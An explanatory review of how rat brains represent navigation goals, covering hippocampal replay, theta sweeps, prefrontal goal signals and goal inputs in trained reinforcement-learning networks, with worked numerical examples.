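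The team decoded 2,028 paths from pauses in running. The paths lasted about a tenth of a second on average and covered between 40 centimetres and 2 metres. When the rat was away from home, the paths ended at the home well more often than anywhere else, and they matched the route the rat was about to take better than the one it had just taken. This was also true in the first 19 trials. Time spent at the home well did not explain the result, since places where the rats spent longer appeared less often. When a rat was about to go somewhere other than home, the replayed paths matched that route instead, and the home well appeared less often.

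A general planner given a new destination each morning would produce roughly this pattern. But the arena had no obstacles, so the rat could have found its way home from the direction alone. Pfeiffer and Foster noted that nobody yet knew whether replay could produce a good route around barriers.

In the honeycomb maze, rats move between raised platforms, and the direct way to the goal is usually unavailable. Yu and colleagues analysed Ormond and O'Keefe's recordings from this maze and found 537 replay events that occurred while the rats stood still at least half a metre from the goal. The replayed paths tended to run straight towards the goal, whichever way the rat was facing. Replay can therefore depict a path that the rat has never taken, although the rat could not have taken it in this maze.

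### Replay that neglects the current goal

Other experiments found replay of places that the animal did not currently want. In one, four rats ran a T-maze with food at the end of one arm and water at the end of the other. The experimenters deprived them of food on some days and water on others, and the rats mostly chose the arm that had what they lacked. Their replay favoured the opposite arm, even while they rested before the first trial of the day. A session of running to the preferred arm did not reverse this. From one recording day to the next, replay in those early rests shifted in the opposite direction from behaviour in 13 of 15 cases.

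In another experiment, rats had to find which of eight maze arms held a reward, keep returning to that arm until the reward moved, then search again. Before a choice, their replay favoured arms that had held the reward earlier and arms they had not visited recently. It did not consistently favour the arm they were about to enter.

Replay also often comes at the wrong time to guide a choice. *Enhanced Reactivation of Remapping Place Cells during Aversive Learning* describes four rats that chose between a safe arm and one where they got a shock. Nearly all their replay occurred at the main reward site, between trials. Replay was very rare just before a choice. In one rat, the only two replay events at that time followed a path up a shock arm, but the rat then took the safe arm.

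Replay may serve different functions before a choice and after its outcome. *Distinct replay signatures for prospective decision-making and memory preservation* (Wimmer, Liu and colleagues, 2023) found that people replayed possible future paths more before a choice when planning was more useful. After they learned the outcome, replay favoured paths they had visited less in the recent past.

### Planning for today's goal or for later ones

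In 2018 Marcelo Mattar and Nathaniel Daw proposed a rule for what an animal should replay. In it, each replayed step updates a stored value, as in the Dyna family of algorithms that *Offline replay supports planning in human reinforcement learning* describes. The agent should first replay the step with the highest priority:

priority(s, a) = gain(s, a) × need(s)

Gain is how much more reward the agent would get from state s onwards if the update changed what the agent did there. Need is how often the agent expects to visit s, which is the entry for s in the current state's row of the successor representation (SR).

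Suppose a walker's stored values at a junction are 2 for turning left and 0 for turning right. Replaying a recent discovery would raise the value of the right turn to 9, so the walker would switch and gain 7. If the junction is one step away and γ is 0.9, the need is 0.9 and the priority, gain times need, is 6.3. Replaying something that raised the left turn from 2 to 3 would have no gain, and so no priority, because a walker who always takes the better turn would go left anyway. A discovery at a junction the walker never expects to pass also has no priority, however large the gain, because the need is 0.

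The rule explains why replay sometimes runs backwards. When an animal finds an unexpected reward, at first only an update to the step just before it brings much gain. Once that step has a new value, updating the one before it also brings gain, and so on back along the route. Before a journey, need matters more, and it is highest for the places just ahead, so replay runs forwards.

The review *The content of hippocampal "replay"* reports that the number of reverse replays rises with the size of the reward, while the number of forward replays does not. In an experiment in *Spatial localization of hippocampal replay requires dopamine signaling*, reverse replay at one end of a new track occurred about 2 times per thousand seconds when both ends gave equal rewards, and about 12 times when that end gave more. However, gain depends on what a reward changes, not just on its size. *Post-learning replay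 of hippocampal-striatal activity is biased by reward-prediction signals* points out that most studies that attributed effects to reward itself did not separate reward from the surprise of getting it.

In Mattar and Daw's model, replay follows the same rule for every goal but produces values that are useful for only one goal. The model also has trouble explaining the results from the hungry and thirsty rats, because a hungry rat has little need of the water arm and little to gain there.

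Sagiv, Akam and colleagues (2025), in *Prioritizing replay when future goals are unknown*, first released in 2024, extend the rule to an animal that does not know what it will want next. Their agent uses replay to build a table called a geodesic representation, which stores how close each action brings it to each place that might become a goal. After replaying a step from s to s′, it moves the entry G(s, a, g) for every candidate goal g towards

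1 if s′ is g, and otherwise γ max_a′ G(s′, a′, g)

Because of the maximum, each finished entry assumes the best route to its goal, and the agent's old policy has no effect on it. In the six-state example, the SR of an agent used to walking 1-2-4 had a 0 for reaching state 5 from state 2. In the geodesic table, once the agent has replayed the steps, the entry for going from 1 to 2 on the way to 5 is 0.9. If the reward moves to 5, the agent can compare 0.9 × 10 for this route with 0.9 × 5 for the route through state 3 and immediately choose the better one.

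Old goals can still affect which entries the agent improves. The agent calculates gain and need separately for each candidate goal, then weights them by how likely that goal is to matter later. With only one possible goal, the rule is the same as Mattar and Daw's. With several, the agent may gain more by improving a route it will want later than by going over one it already knows.

This fits the data on neglected goals well. In the T-maze, the rats' needs changed between days, so the arm a rat was ignoring would soon matter again. In the eight-arm maze, an old reward site could become the current one again. Pfeiffer and Foster moved the home well each day, so the rats had little reason to rehearse the way to the previous day's well. Their replay led to the current one.

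But the theory's success depends on what the rat expects to want, which nobody can observe directly. If a modeller can choose the expectations after seeing the replay, almost any pattern will fit. A fairer test would give two groups of rats the same current goal, after old goals had often returned for the first group and never for the second. If the theory is right, only the first group should keep replaying the old goals.

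Both theories also assume that replay exists to improve later choices. But in *A unifying account of replay as context-driven memory reactivation*, replay doesn't update values. Rewards affect it because animals store striking events more strongly, which makes those memories easier to reactivate. *A model of hippocampal replay driven by experience and environmental structure facilitates spatial learning* (Diekmann and colleagues, 2023) selects experiences to replay by their strength and their similarity to the one just replayed, and suppresses those replayed recently. This can also produce sequences the animal never experienced. A replayed path to a goal is therefore weaker evidence of planning than it seems.

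Interventions show at least that ripples matter for memory. In rats learning to alternate between places, disrupting ripples during waking pauses impairs learning, and lengthening the ripples improves it. *Post-learning Hippocampal Replay Selectively Reinforces Spatial Memory for Highly Rewarded Locations* reports that rats did better on harder versions of a familiar task when the reward was large, and that disrupting ripples reduced this advantage. These experiments changed whether replay happened, but none replaced a replayed path to one goal with a path to another to see where the rat went.

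### A regular scan from side to side

Theta sweeps occur while the animal is moving, when it could use a plan immediately. Researchers had long known that as a rat approaches a fork in a maze, sweeps alternate between the two arms, as though the rat were considering each in turn.

Vollan, Gardner and colleagues (2025), in *Left–right-alternating theta sweeps in entorhinal–hippocampal maps of space*, found the same alternation when rats had no choice to make. They recorded hundreds of cells at once in the entorhinal cortex and the neighbouring parasubiculum of 16 rats, most often while the rats searched an open box for scattered food. Sweeps pointed about 24 degrees to one side of the head, then the same angle to the other. In 80 per cent of sets of three successive sweeps, the direction switched sides each time, compared with 61 per cent in shuffled data. Sweeps averaged 22.5 centimetres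 in length. Place cells in the hippocampus produced matching sweeps about 20 milliseconds later, so they may inherit their sweeps from the grid cells.

The sweeps kept alternating in darkness, in new environments and in REM sleep. On raised tracks, they ran off the edge into empty space where the rat had never been and could not go, so this scan isn't a search through available routes. It may be a way of covering the surroundings. In a simulation, an agent that pointed each sweep where it would overlap least with earlier ones soon began alternating, at 33 degrees to either side.

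*A systems model of alternating theta sweeps via firing rate adaptation* reproduces this pattern with cells that become less responsive after firing, which pushes the next sweep to the other side. The brain therefore need not calculate anything about coverage to produce it.

These results also cast doubt on the older evidence of deliberation at forks in a maze. *Decoding Medial Entorhinal Cortical Dynamics Produces Planning‐Like Alternations in Hippocampal theta Sequences* describes a simulation of straight left-right sweeps that ignored the shape of a T-maze. The researchers generated spikes from place cells with fields on or near the maze and decoded them in the usual way. The decoder could only output positions on the maze, so the sweeps appeared to run down the left and right arms in turn, as they might if an animal were deliberating.

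### Sweeps that turn towards a target

Three studies published in July and August 2026 found that the scan can change direction. The tasks were chasing food that the rat could sense, heading for a remembered place in a maze of platforms, and remembering where water was in an open arena.

The first, Vollan, Schellenberger and colleagues' *Adaptive modulation of theta sweeps in the brain's navigation circuit*, is by the Norwegian group that found the regular scan. Rats chased food that the researchers dangled from a fishing rod. Their sweeps narrowed and pointed at the food instead of spreading to both sides. The rats didn't need to learn a goal location first. When a rat lost the food for a moment and found it again, its sweeps turned before its head did.

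The sweeps seem to reflect more than an upcoming turn of the body. Norwegian SciTech News' *The Brain's Searchlight* (2026) describes how the team looked for moments when the food swung round behind the rat, so that the rat had to turn one way while the food continued the other way. The sweeps followed the food, sometimes while the rat sat still. In a second experiment, rats entered a dead-end corridor too narrow to turn round in. Just before they began to back out, the direction signal that steers the sweeps rotated by 180 degrees, towards the exit. Nothing external was attracting the signal at that moment, but the exit lay in the direction the rat was about to move, so this experiment can't separate a goal from an intended movement.

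The honeycomb maze separates them better, because rats in it often have to move sideways or away from the goal. Yu and colleagues decoded 137,651 sweeps from five rats. Sweep directions clustered most strongly around the goal direction, less around the movement direction and only weakly around the head direction. When a rat moved away from the goal, its sweeps tended to run backwards.

Yu and colleagues also analysed recordings from Pfeiffer and Foster's arena, which give a better sense of the size of the effect. They scored each sweep from 1 if it pointed straight at the home well to −1 if it pointed directly away. The estimated average was 0.07 while rats searched for the unpredictable well and 0.16 while they headed home. An average of 0.16 would result if 16 per cent of sweeps pointed straight at the well and the rest pointed in random directions. Decoding errors make any alignment look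 weaker than it is, but the goal clearly biases the sweeps without determining the direction of each one.

When the goal in the honeycomb maze moved, sweeps pointed more towards the new goal than the old one in the four rats that learned the change. The fifth rat kept going to the old goal, and the team left it out of this comparison. The recordings began only after the four had been trained to go to the new goal, in one case over six days, so they don't show whether the sweeps would have shifted towards it on the first trip after the move.

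In the third study, *Goal-directed hippocampal theta sweeps during memory-guided navigation*, rats either searched at random for water or remembered three places that had it. These places changed from session to session. Mesa (2026), in *New findings begin to resolve theta sweep debate*, reports that left-right sweeps continued during the memory task, interspersed with sweeps towards the goals. These goal-directed sweeps predicted the rats' upcoming paths and were coordinated with activity in the prefrontal cortex.

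Together, the studies are good evidence that the brain has a default scan, and that a goal or anything else that holds the animal's attention can redirect it. It is less clear whether remembered goals and moving food redirect the scan through the same mechanism.

### Where the goal enters the circuit

In the Norwegian recordings, ordinary head-direction cells kept indicating where the head pointed while the sweeps followed the food. A separate set of direction cells in the parasubiculum turned with the sweeps and appears to steer them. This suggests that the map and the head-direction signal can stay the same while another signal determines which part of the map the rat samples, which is close to what the claim about separate goals requires.

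Yu and colleagues simulated a network along these lines, in which direction cells drive place cells. The network scans from left to right by default, but an extra input that signals the goal's direction to the direction cells turns the sweeps towards the goal, with no other change to the network needed. If the brain works this way, that input is something like a goal slot. Yu and colleagues suggest it might come from the retrosplenial cortex, towards the back of the brain, or the medial prefrontal cortex.

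The third study, from Cornell University, describes a different mechanism, in which some CA1 cells encode the direction of the goal relative to the animal and, together with weaker inhibition, generate the goal-directed sweeps. That would put part of the goal signal inside the hippocampal map, making the goal less separable from the map. Yu and colleagues tested a related idea in the honeycomb maze and found that cells tuned to the goal's direction fired no faster during goal-directed sweeps than during other sweeps. The tasks differed, so both studies could be right.

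In either case, the sweep seems to start with the direction of the goal already given. A search is harder, because it has to try moves from the present position until one leads to the goal. The direction alone is enough in the honeycomb maze, but in a town with walls and dead ends it would often send a rat the wrong way. Sweeps are also short, averaging less than a quarter of a metre in the open box. They lengthen when the goal is further away, but Edvard Moser, one of the Norwegian team's leaders, told Mesa that they look like a short-distance planning mechanism. How they connect to longer plans is an open question.

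### Do rats act on their sweeps?

In the honeycomb maze, sweeps during the last five seconds before two platforms rose pointed more consistently at the goal when the rat then chose correctly. The difference remained after Yu and colleagues controlled for distance from the goal, which affects both the sweeps and the number of mistakes. The sweeps did not predict which way the rat would face or move next, so they were not simply early signs of movement.

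A rat that is paying attention, or that remembers the goal well, might have better-aimed sweeps and make better choices without one causing the other. To rule this out, researchers have to change the sweeps. *Disruption of theta-timescale spiking impairs learning but spares hippocampal replay* (Joshi, Comrie and colleagues, 2026) suggests that the fine timing of spikes within theta cycles contributes to learning. It also counts against the idea, favoured by Yu and colleagues, that replay forms by joining up earlier sweeps. But an earlier experiment, which disrupted theta sequences by stimulating inhibitory cells in the entorhinal cortex, impaired later replay as well as learning, so it is still unclear how theta sequences and replay are related.

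Scrambling every sweep could impair learning for many reasons, so aiming sweeps at the wrong place would be more informative. This may now be feasible. *A BIHEMISPHERIC CIRCUIT MECHANISM UNDERLIES ALTERNATING THETA SWEEPS IN PARAHIPPOCAMPAL NETWORKS* reports that inactivating the entorhinal and parasubicular area in one half of the brain biases sweeps towards the opposite side. If a similar method could tilt a rat's sweeps away from a remembered goal just before the platforms rose, and the rat then chose the platform on the side the sweeps were tilted towards, that would be much stronger evidence that the sweep is part of the plan.

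## Recordings and silencing of prefrontal goal signals

If the simple division of labour is right, the signal that turns a theta sweep towards a goal comes from the prefrontal cortex. Such a signal is harder to identify than a place cell. A rat on its way to a well on the right is also facing right, running at a certain speed and expecting a drink soon, and a cell that tracks any of these can be mistaken for a goal cell. Researchers therefore need tasks in which the same stretch of ground can lead to different goals. To find out whether the animal uses the signal, they also have to disrupt the signal and see where the animal goes.

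### A destination that lasts the whole run

In *The orbitofrontal cortex maps future navigational goals*, Basu, Gebauer and colleagues (2021) used a two-metre track with ten water wells, 20 centimetres apart. Only two wells gave water at any time, and the rat had to run back and forth between them and lick each one for one to two seconds before the water came. After at least six correct choices in a row, the water moved to a new pair. A given well was therefore the rat's destination in some blocks and not in others.

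The team recorded 2,927 orbitofrontal cells in four rats. Most fired faster as the rat neared its goal, at a rate that depended on which well it was heading for. Their firing differed less between wells when the rat merely ran over them. A decoder could identify the well where the rat was licking regardless of which side the rat had come from, and even when the researchers had trained the decoder without any trials using that pair of wells. The cells thus encode places, not just practised runs, and mainly the places the rat is heading for.

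The pattern for the next well emerged about 1.1 seconds before the rat set off, while the pattern for the well it was leaving faded. The switch was abrupt and skipped the wells in between, which a replayed path would have passed through. The new pattern lasted until the rat arrived, and the direction, speed, acceleration and length of the run could not account for the pattern. When a rat was about to make a mistake, its cells signalled the wrong well it was heading for as accurately as they signalled the right well on other runs. The signal therefore follows the rat's choice rather than the location of the water.

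Individual cells' firing rates varied during a run, and the activity of the whole population changed in much the same way whatever the destination. The differences between destinations lay nearly at right angles to this shared change, and the patterns for two wells stayed about the same distance apart throughout the run. A simple linear model given the activity at the start of a run could simulate the activity that followed, including on runs to the wrong well. The rat seems to choose a destination at the start and keep representing it as it runs.

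### Disturbing the destination

To test whether the rats used this signal, Basu and colleagues made orbitofrontal cells in three rats sensitive to light, then made the cells fire with brief laser pulses, which scrambles their activity instead of silencing it. During 40 seconds of pulses, the rats went to wrong wells more often, and the errors gradually subsided after the pulses stopped. Six seconds of pulses caused more errors on the next run if they began as the rat set off than if they began as it started to lick. By the following trial, the rats had largely recovered. In a separate experiment, silencing orbitofrontal cells with a drug also increased errors.

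The quick recovery suggests that the pulses disrupted the target of a single run but not the rat's memory of which two wells currently gave water. That would fit a goal slot, but the errors could also have come from the rat forgetting which of the two wells it had just left, which it must remember to choose correctly on this track. The team did not record the hippocampus during the pulses, so the experiment can't show whether the map stayed intact. They also did not try to plant a new goal, for example by imitating the pattern for well 8 to see whether the rat would go there.

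*Keeping the goal in mind* (Spiers, 2008) discusses a patient who was repeatedly drawn to unintended places while trying to get somewhere else. Basu and colleagues cite earlier studies in which damage to the lower, inner part of the prefrontal cortex, which includes the orbitofrontal cortex, made both people and rats worse at reaching an exact destination. These cases support a prefrontal role in keeping to a goal, but since such damage usually covers a large area, they don't show which cells represent the goal.

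### Two sets of goals on one track

Golipour and colleagues, from the same laboratory, recorded the hippocampal map while the goals changed. Their rats ran along a track with the same ten-well layout and visited three wells in turn, one at each end and one near the middle, where they stopped when running in either direction. Each session had three blocks, with the same middle well in blocks 1 and 3 and a different one in block 2. If CA1 activity depends on the goals, activity in block 1 should resemble block 3 more than block 2, whereas if it only drifts with time, it should resemble block 2 more.

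The team recorded 1,861 CA1 cells in nine rats. Decoders fitted to each block separately located the rat with an average error of 12.7 centimetres, and a decoder fitted to all three blocks together had an error of 12.6 centimetres. A decoder fitted to one block was also accurate when applied unchanged to the others, so the map passes the fair version of the coding test.

The goals still affected the same cells. Firing strength changed in 40.2 per cent of stably tuned place cells and in 32 per cent of cells with little spatial tuning. Among spatially tuned cells, population activity patterns had a correlation of 0.77 between the two blocks with the same goals but only 0.61 between blocks 1 and 2, which is the opposite of what drift would have produced.

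The researchers then split the population's activity into components that varied with position and a component that varied with the set of goals. The two main position components accounted for about 40 per cent of the variation and the goal component for about 5 per cent. A decoder using only the goal component distinguished the sets of goals but was worse at locating the rat. Using only the position components, it located the rat well but identified the goals little better than chance.

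The components were nearly at right angles. With about 200 cells in each recording, two directions chosen at random would typically be within about four degrees of a right angle, so the arrangement is not necessarily a special design for keeping goals out of the map.

The change of goal was also small. Two of the three goals never moved, and the middle one moved by at most 60 centimetres. The rat crossed the same places in the same order in every block, so a successor representation (SR) of those places would hardly have changed either, apart from the time the rat spent at the middle well. The results count against a map whose layout shifts to suit each new goal, but they don't show whether the map is neutral or reflects the rat's habits.

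### A signal for the block instead of the next stop

The same team recorded 708 cells in the medial prefrontal cortex and 503 in the nucleus reuniens, the thalamic relay between that area and the hippocampus. A decoder given two seconds of activity identified the current set of goals about 75 per cent of the time in either area and 71 per cent of the time in CA1, compared with 50 per cent by chance. It worked whether the rat was running or standing at a well. After the middle well changed, the signal in all three areas took one or two trials of four runs each to switch, or up to eight runs, even though lights under the wells marked the change and water was already waiting at the new well.

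Activity in the medial prefrontal cortex and the nucleus reuniens marked the block's whole set of goals, but at the start of a run it did not reveal which of the three wells the rat would visit next. The orbitofrontal signal came closer to identifying the next goal. A route planner needs the next destination, so the medial prefrontal signal could not be its only goal input. Golipour and colleagues describe the medial prefrontal signal as a context that keeps memories of different episodes apart, and it may have little to do with steering.

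Cells outside the prefrontal cortex also encoded the set of goals. With 100 cells from each area, the researchers could identify the set about as well from CA1 as from the medial prefrontal cortex or the relay. The areas differed much more in how well they encoded position. Even with all the recorded cells, estimates of position from the medial prefrontal cortex were off by about 38 centimetres, or nearly two wells.

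### Silencing the relay to the hippocampus

To test whether CA1 depends on this circuit for its goal signal, the team used light to silence cells in the nucleus reuniens of four rats and compared sessions with and without the laser.

| Measure | Without silencing | With silencing | Reliable difference? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CA1 place cells whose firing strength depended on the goals | 39.1% | 29.6% | Yes |
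| Accuracy in identifying the set of goals from 150 CA1 cells | 72.8% | 65.6% | Yes |
| Error in locating the rat from CA1 activity | 10.9 cm | 11.9 cm | No |
| The rats' accuracy on the task | 89.5% | 86.5% | No |
| Running speed | 20.7 cm/s | 19.2 cm/s | No |

Silencing the relay also affected the replay that precedes a run. The replayed sequences normally favour the stretch up to the middle goal, and shift when that goal moves. With the relay silenced, they represented the middle goal less and no longer shifted reliably, while the sequences before runs to the ends of the track were largely unchanged. This is direct evidence that a signal from outside the hippocampus helps direct the sequences towards a goal, although the reduction at the middle goal was only just statistically significant.

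Silencing the relay cells reduced the accuracy of identifying the set of goals from 72.8 to 65.6 per cent. Guessing would be right half the time, so about two-thirds of the advantage over guessing remained. That signal may have come through other pathways, or from relay cells that the light failed to silence. It is also unclear whether the signal originates in the medial prefrontal cortex, because the team never silenced that area.

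A bigger difficulty is that the rats performed just as well with a weaker goal signal in CA1. Golipour and colleagues cite an experiment in which rats with hippocampal lesions still learned and performed normally on this maze. Earlier work found that performance did depend on the orbitofrontal cortex and on dopamine release in the nucleus accumbens, a region beneath the cortex that is involved in motivation. The silencing experiment therefore shows that two kinds of information in CA1 can be separated, but not that they are parts of a planner the rats used to solve the task. Golipour and colleagues suggest that the goal signal in CA1 helps animals plan ahead in more complicated surroundings. To test this, researchers would have to silence the relay while rats run a maze they can't solve without a hippocampus.

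### Knowledge of how goals follow one another

In *A cellular basis for mapping behavioural structure*, El-Gaby, Harris and colleagues (2024) trained 13 mice in a maze with a three-by-three grid of platforms. Four platforms gave water in a fixed order, in a repeating loop. The mice then faced new loops, up to 40 in all, that differed only in where the four rewards were.

On the first trial of a new loop, a mouse reaches the fourth platform without ever having gone from there to the first for water. Experienced mice still took the shortest path back to the first platform more often than chance, and more often than they returned there too early, after the second or third reward. Mice on their early loops showed no such preference. Mice could therefore infer a step they had never practised, but only after much practice with loops of the same kind.

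In seven of the mice, the team recorded cells in the medial frontal cortex, mostly in the prelimbic area, which is part of the medial prefrontal cortex. Of these cells, 74 per cent tracked the mouse's progress towards its next reward. One cell might fire halfway there, for example, whether the trip was long or short and wherever it led. These cells are a good example of goal-agnostic machinery, since they tracked progress towards any goal.

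Many of the cells also preferred one of the four stages of a loop, and changed their preferred stage when the loop changed. El-Gaby and colleagues explain this with a model in which cells form rings, each anchored to one step, such as getting water at platform 1. When the mouse takes that step, activity starts at the anchor and moves round the ring as the mouse collects more rewards, returning to the anchor after four. A cell a quarter of the way round the ring for platform 1 fires one reward after the mouse drinks there, which is at platform 9 in a loop of platforms 1, 9, 5 and 7, and at platform 8 in a loop of 3, 6, 1 and 8. The cell's preferred stage changes even though its delay after platform 1 stays the same.

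Several rings are active at once, so together they contain the order of the coming goals. Suppose the mouse is drinking at platform 5 in the loop 1, 9, 5, 7:

| Ring anchored to water at | Rewards since the mouse drank there | Rewards until it is due there again |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Platform 7 | 3 | 1 |
| Platform 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Platform 9 | 1 | 3 |
| Platform 5 | 0 | 4 |

The plan in the last column is to go to 7, then 1, then 9, then back to 5. When activity on a ring nears the ring's anchor again, it makes the mouse more likely to go to the anchor's platform.

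The evidence for the rings is statistically strong, though many cells don't fit them. The researchers identified each cell's anchor from some loops and tested it on another. Of the 738 cells with a preferred stage, 39 per cent kept their delay, compared with 25 per cent expected by chance. A cell's activity at its usual point in the ring also helped predict whether the mouse would return to the anchor step, up to tens of seconds later. This held after the researchers controlled for the mouse's choices on the previous ten trials.

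These cells hold much more than a goal. The length of the rings reflects a learned fact about the world, that the water returns to the first platform after four rewards. Some rings are anchored at steps between rewards, so the same population holds both the goals a planner should start from and parts of the route it should produce.

The structure also seems to be built into the network. During sleep, cells with the same anchor tended to fire together if they were close on the ring, as much before the day's tasks as after them.

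Within a familiar structure, the goals are easy to replace. A new loop only has to start the rings in a different order, and the network needs no new connections. This resembles a form with four blanks, which an animal can fill in with any four places. A goal of another kind needs another form. Two mice went on to learn loops with five rewards, and their cells kept tracking progress towards each goal but now fitted rings of five. (A later network model, the spacetime attractor, builds on these findings.)

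It is harder to tell whether the blanks contain goals or memories of a routine. The mouse's own steps start the activity on each ring, and in a repeating loop the places it visited last time are also the places it wants to visit next. El-Gaby and colleagues suggest an intervention that could help, though they did not try it in the study. Stimulating cells in a chosen ring should make the mouse choose a particular place tens of seconds after the stimulation ends.

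### Working out a goal and holding one

Lesions suggest that the medial prefrontal cortex matters more for working out the next goal than for holding a known one. In *The medial prefrontal cortex is required for prospective navigation*, Lee, Cho and Jo (2026) trained rats in a water maze whose hidden platform moved 27 degrees around a circle after every trial, always in the same direction. The platform's first position each day was random, but a rat that knew the rule could predict the next three. Rats in a control group had the same four positions each day in an unpredictable order. From the second day, the control rats took longer to find the platform, so the other rats had evidently learned to use the rule.

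The team then destroyed, on average, 77 per cent of the medial prefrontal cortex in 11 rats. These rats took longer to find the moving platform than rats without lesions. Similar damage to the neighbouring anterior cingulate cortex caused no clear impairment, and by the fourth day the rats with medial prefrontal lesions were slower than the rats with that damage too. They swam as fast as the others and returned to the platform's previous position as often. In another task, where the platform stayed in one place for all four of a day's trials, they found it as quickly as the others.

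These rats could therefore remember a new goal each day and navigate to it without most of their medial prefrontal cortex. The week they had spent getting used to the pool may have helped, because the same research group had previously found that long exposure to a maze can protect this ability. But the rats couldn't use a rule to work out the next goal from the last one. Lee and colleagues can't say whether the damage stopped the rats from learning the rule or from applying it. Either way, the medial prefrontal cortex is unlikely to be the only place where a rat holds its current goal. The result also fits the recordings on the track, where this area carried the block's set of goals but not the next destination.

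### Goals and places in both areas

The orbitofrontal cortex is a better candidate for a goal slot, but it isn't the only region that represents the goal. *Flexible goal learning involves coordinated population activity* describes simultaneous recordings from CA1 and the medial orbitofrontal cortex. Each day, five rats learned two hidden food sites on a cheeseboard maze, both more than 50 centimetres from the previous day's sites. They also explored the board before and after the day's 40 training trials, so the researchers could see where cells fired when the board had no food.

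| Share of the main type of cell (pyramidal cells) | Medial orbitofrontal cortex | CA1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fired most near the old goals before training, or near the new ones after it | 148 of 229 (65%) | 93 of 191 (49%) |
| Fired most near the old goals before training, and near the new ones after it | 93 of 229 (41%) | 58 of 191 (30%) |

More orbitofrontal than CA1 cells followed the goals, but CA1 cells encoded position more precisely. The criterion for following a goal was generous, because the place where a cell fired most had to share only one 5-centimetre square with the goal's surroundings. The percentages are therefore more useful for comparing the two brain areas than for counting goal cells. The areas differed in degree, and many cells in each responded to both places and goals.

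The two areas also carried partly different information. A decoder identified the phase of a trial, such as running to the second site or eating there, more accurately with cells from both areas than with cells from either one. The larger number of cells was not the only reason, because replacing 30 or 40 per cent of a group of CA1 cells with the same number of orbitofrontal cells also improved decoding. Rhythmic activity in the two areas was more closely synchronised while the rats were running to the food than while they were at the food, and the synchrony during running grew stronger with learning. That would make sense if the areas exchange information on the way to a goal, but the recordings can't show the direction of the exchange or whether the rats need it.

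Interventions on the hippocampus show that its map also influences the prefrontal cortex. *The dorsal and ventral hippocampus contribute differentially to spatial working memory* reports that silencing the hippocampus during a memory task changed where prefrontal cells fired. Silencing the dorsal part did this in both the sample and choice phases of a trial, while silencing the ventral part did it only in the sample phase. Lee and colleagues cite a 2009 study in which damage to the ventral and intermediate hippocampus abolished anticipatory activity in the medial prefrontal cortex of rats. Basu and colleagues cite a 2017 study in which suppressing the output of the ventral hippocampus impaired the orbitofrontal cortex's encoding of how a task is organised.

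The intervention test provides good evidence for separation in only one direction. Weakening the goal signal in CA1 spared the coding of place, but disturbing the hippocampus changed activity in prefrontal areas. The hippocampal experiments did not measure the orbitofrontal signal for the next destination, which might be more robust. Rats with hippocampal lesions still go to the right wells on the ten-well track, so a working target and some knowledge of where the wells are must come from outside the hippocampus, although a straight track requires only a very simple map.

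## Trained networks: where goals enter and whether they can be swapped

Researchers can read every connection in an artificial network and write a new goal into it by setting the values of its units. Nobody can yet do either in a rat's prefrontal cortex. If a network keeps its goal separate from its knowledge of the world, an engineer may have built in that separation by giving the network an input for the goal, or it may have developed during training without anyone designing it. Only the second case is evidence about what training tends to produce, and some of the best-known results involve a little of both.

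### Agents with an input for the goal

In the successor-feature scheme of Barreto and colleagues, the user changes the agent's goal by changing a vector of weights. But the designers have to choose the features, and the agent needs a stock of old policies. Forward-backward representations, which Ahmed Touati and Yann Ollivier introduced in 2021, avoid both requirements. The agent first learns without any rewards. It learns a vector B(s′) for every state, and a vector F(s, a, z) for every action in every state under a goal vector z. Apart from a correction for how often each state appears in the training data, the two multiply to give an SR:

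M_z(s, a, s′) ≈ F(s, a, z) · B(s′)

This SR starts from an action a in state s and assumes that the agent then follows its policy for z. To set a new goal, the user turns a list of rewards into a vector:

z = Σ r(s′) B(s′)

The agent then takes the action with the highest F(s, a, z) · z. This product is the action's value because, as in V = MR, it multiplies expected visits by rewards.

In principle, this removes the SR's dependence on old goals. Each z has its own policy, so the predictions for a trip to the pharmacy assume that the walker is going to the pharmacy. But the agent does no planning when it gets a new goal. It has practised on many values of z in advance, and F may be wrong for a z unlike any of those.

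Two goals can also produce the same vector if it is too short. In the earlier six-state example, state 2 leads to 4 or 5 and state 3 leads to 6. Suppose z has two entries, and training has given states 4 and 5 the same B, (1, 0), and state 6 the vector (0, 1). Rewards of 10, 0 and 5 in states 4, 5 and 6 give z = (10, 5), and so do rewards of 0, 10 and 5. The agent correctly goes to state 2 in both cases, but then has no basis for choosing between 4 and 5. A longer vector would fix this example, but a realistic environment has far more states than any practical vector has entries.

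The user can therefore swap this agent's goal without changing the network itself. This doesn't show that the network contains a goal-free map. B is the same for every goal, but F takes the goal as an input and can mix it with knowledge of the world in whatever way results from training.

An agent with a goal input can do well on average but fail badly on particular goals. In *General agents need world models*, Richens, Everitt and Abel (2025) trained agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions, where each goal was a sequence of sub-goals. Agents with more training data could handle longer sequences. But at every sequence length and amount of data tested, the agent failed completely on some goals.

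### A plan spread over space and time

The most detailed study of a learned separation is *A mechanistic theory of planning in prefrontal cortex* by Jensen, Doohan and colleagues (2026; first version 2025). They designed a planner, the spacetime attractor, around the finding that prefrontal cells can hold several coming steps of a sequence at once. Then they trained ordinary networks on planning tasks to see whether the same design would appear by itself.

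In the spacetime attractor, each cell stands for one place at one delay. The cell for "bakery, in three steps" fires when the agent expects to be at the bakery after three moves. Cells that could belong to the same trip, such as "square, in two steps" and "bakery, in three steps", excite each other. Cells for different places at the same delay inhibit each other. The wiring therefore contains a copy of the street map for every step of the plan. The agent's current position enters at delay zero. The goal enters as a reward for each place at each future delay. For someone with a restaurant booking in two hours and a cinema ticket in four, the restaurant cell at delay two and the cinema cell at delay four would each receive an input.

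The activity settles roughly where

r_d(i) ∝ exp(βR_d(i)) × Σ_j A_ij r_{d−1}(j) × Σ_k A_ki r_{d+1}(k)

Here r_d(i) is the activity of the cell that represents being at place i in d steps, R_d(i) is the reward for being there then, and β sets how much reward counts. A_ij is 1 if a single step leads from j to i, and 0 otherwise. A cell is strongly active if being at its place at that time is rewarding, and if the agent can get there from where it expects to be one step earlier and go on to where it expects to be one step later.

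Suppose an agent stands at a fork where the left street leads to a bakery and the right street to a pharmacy, so each trip takes two steps. Both streets start with an activity of 0.5, and the reward input makes the bakery cell count three times as much as the pharmacy cell. The bakery's share is then 3 × 0.5 out of 3 × 0.5 + 0.5, or 0.75. The left street is the only way to the bakery, so its activity also rises to 0.75. On the next round the bakery and the left street both reach 0.9, then 0.96, and soon the plan is entirely on the left. (The real model changes all its cells gradually instead of in turns.) If the reward moves to the pharmacy, the same wiring settles on the right street, again without the agent trying one route after another.

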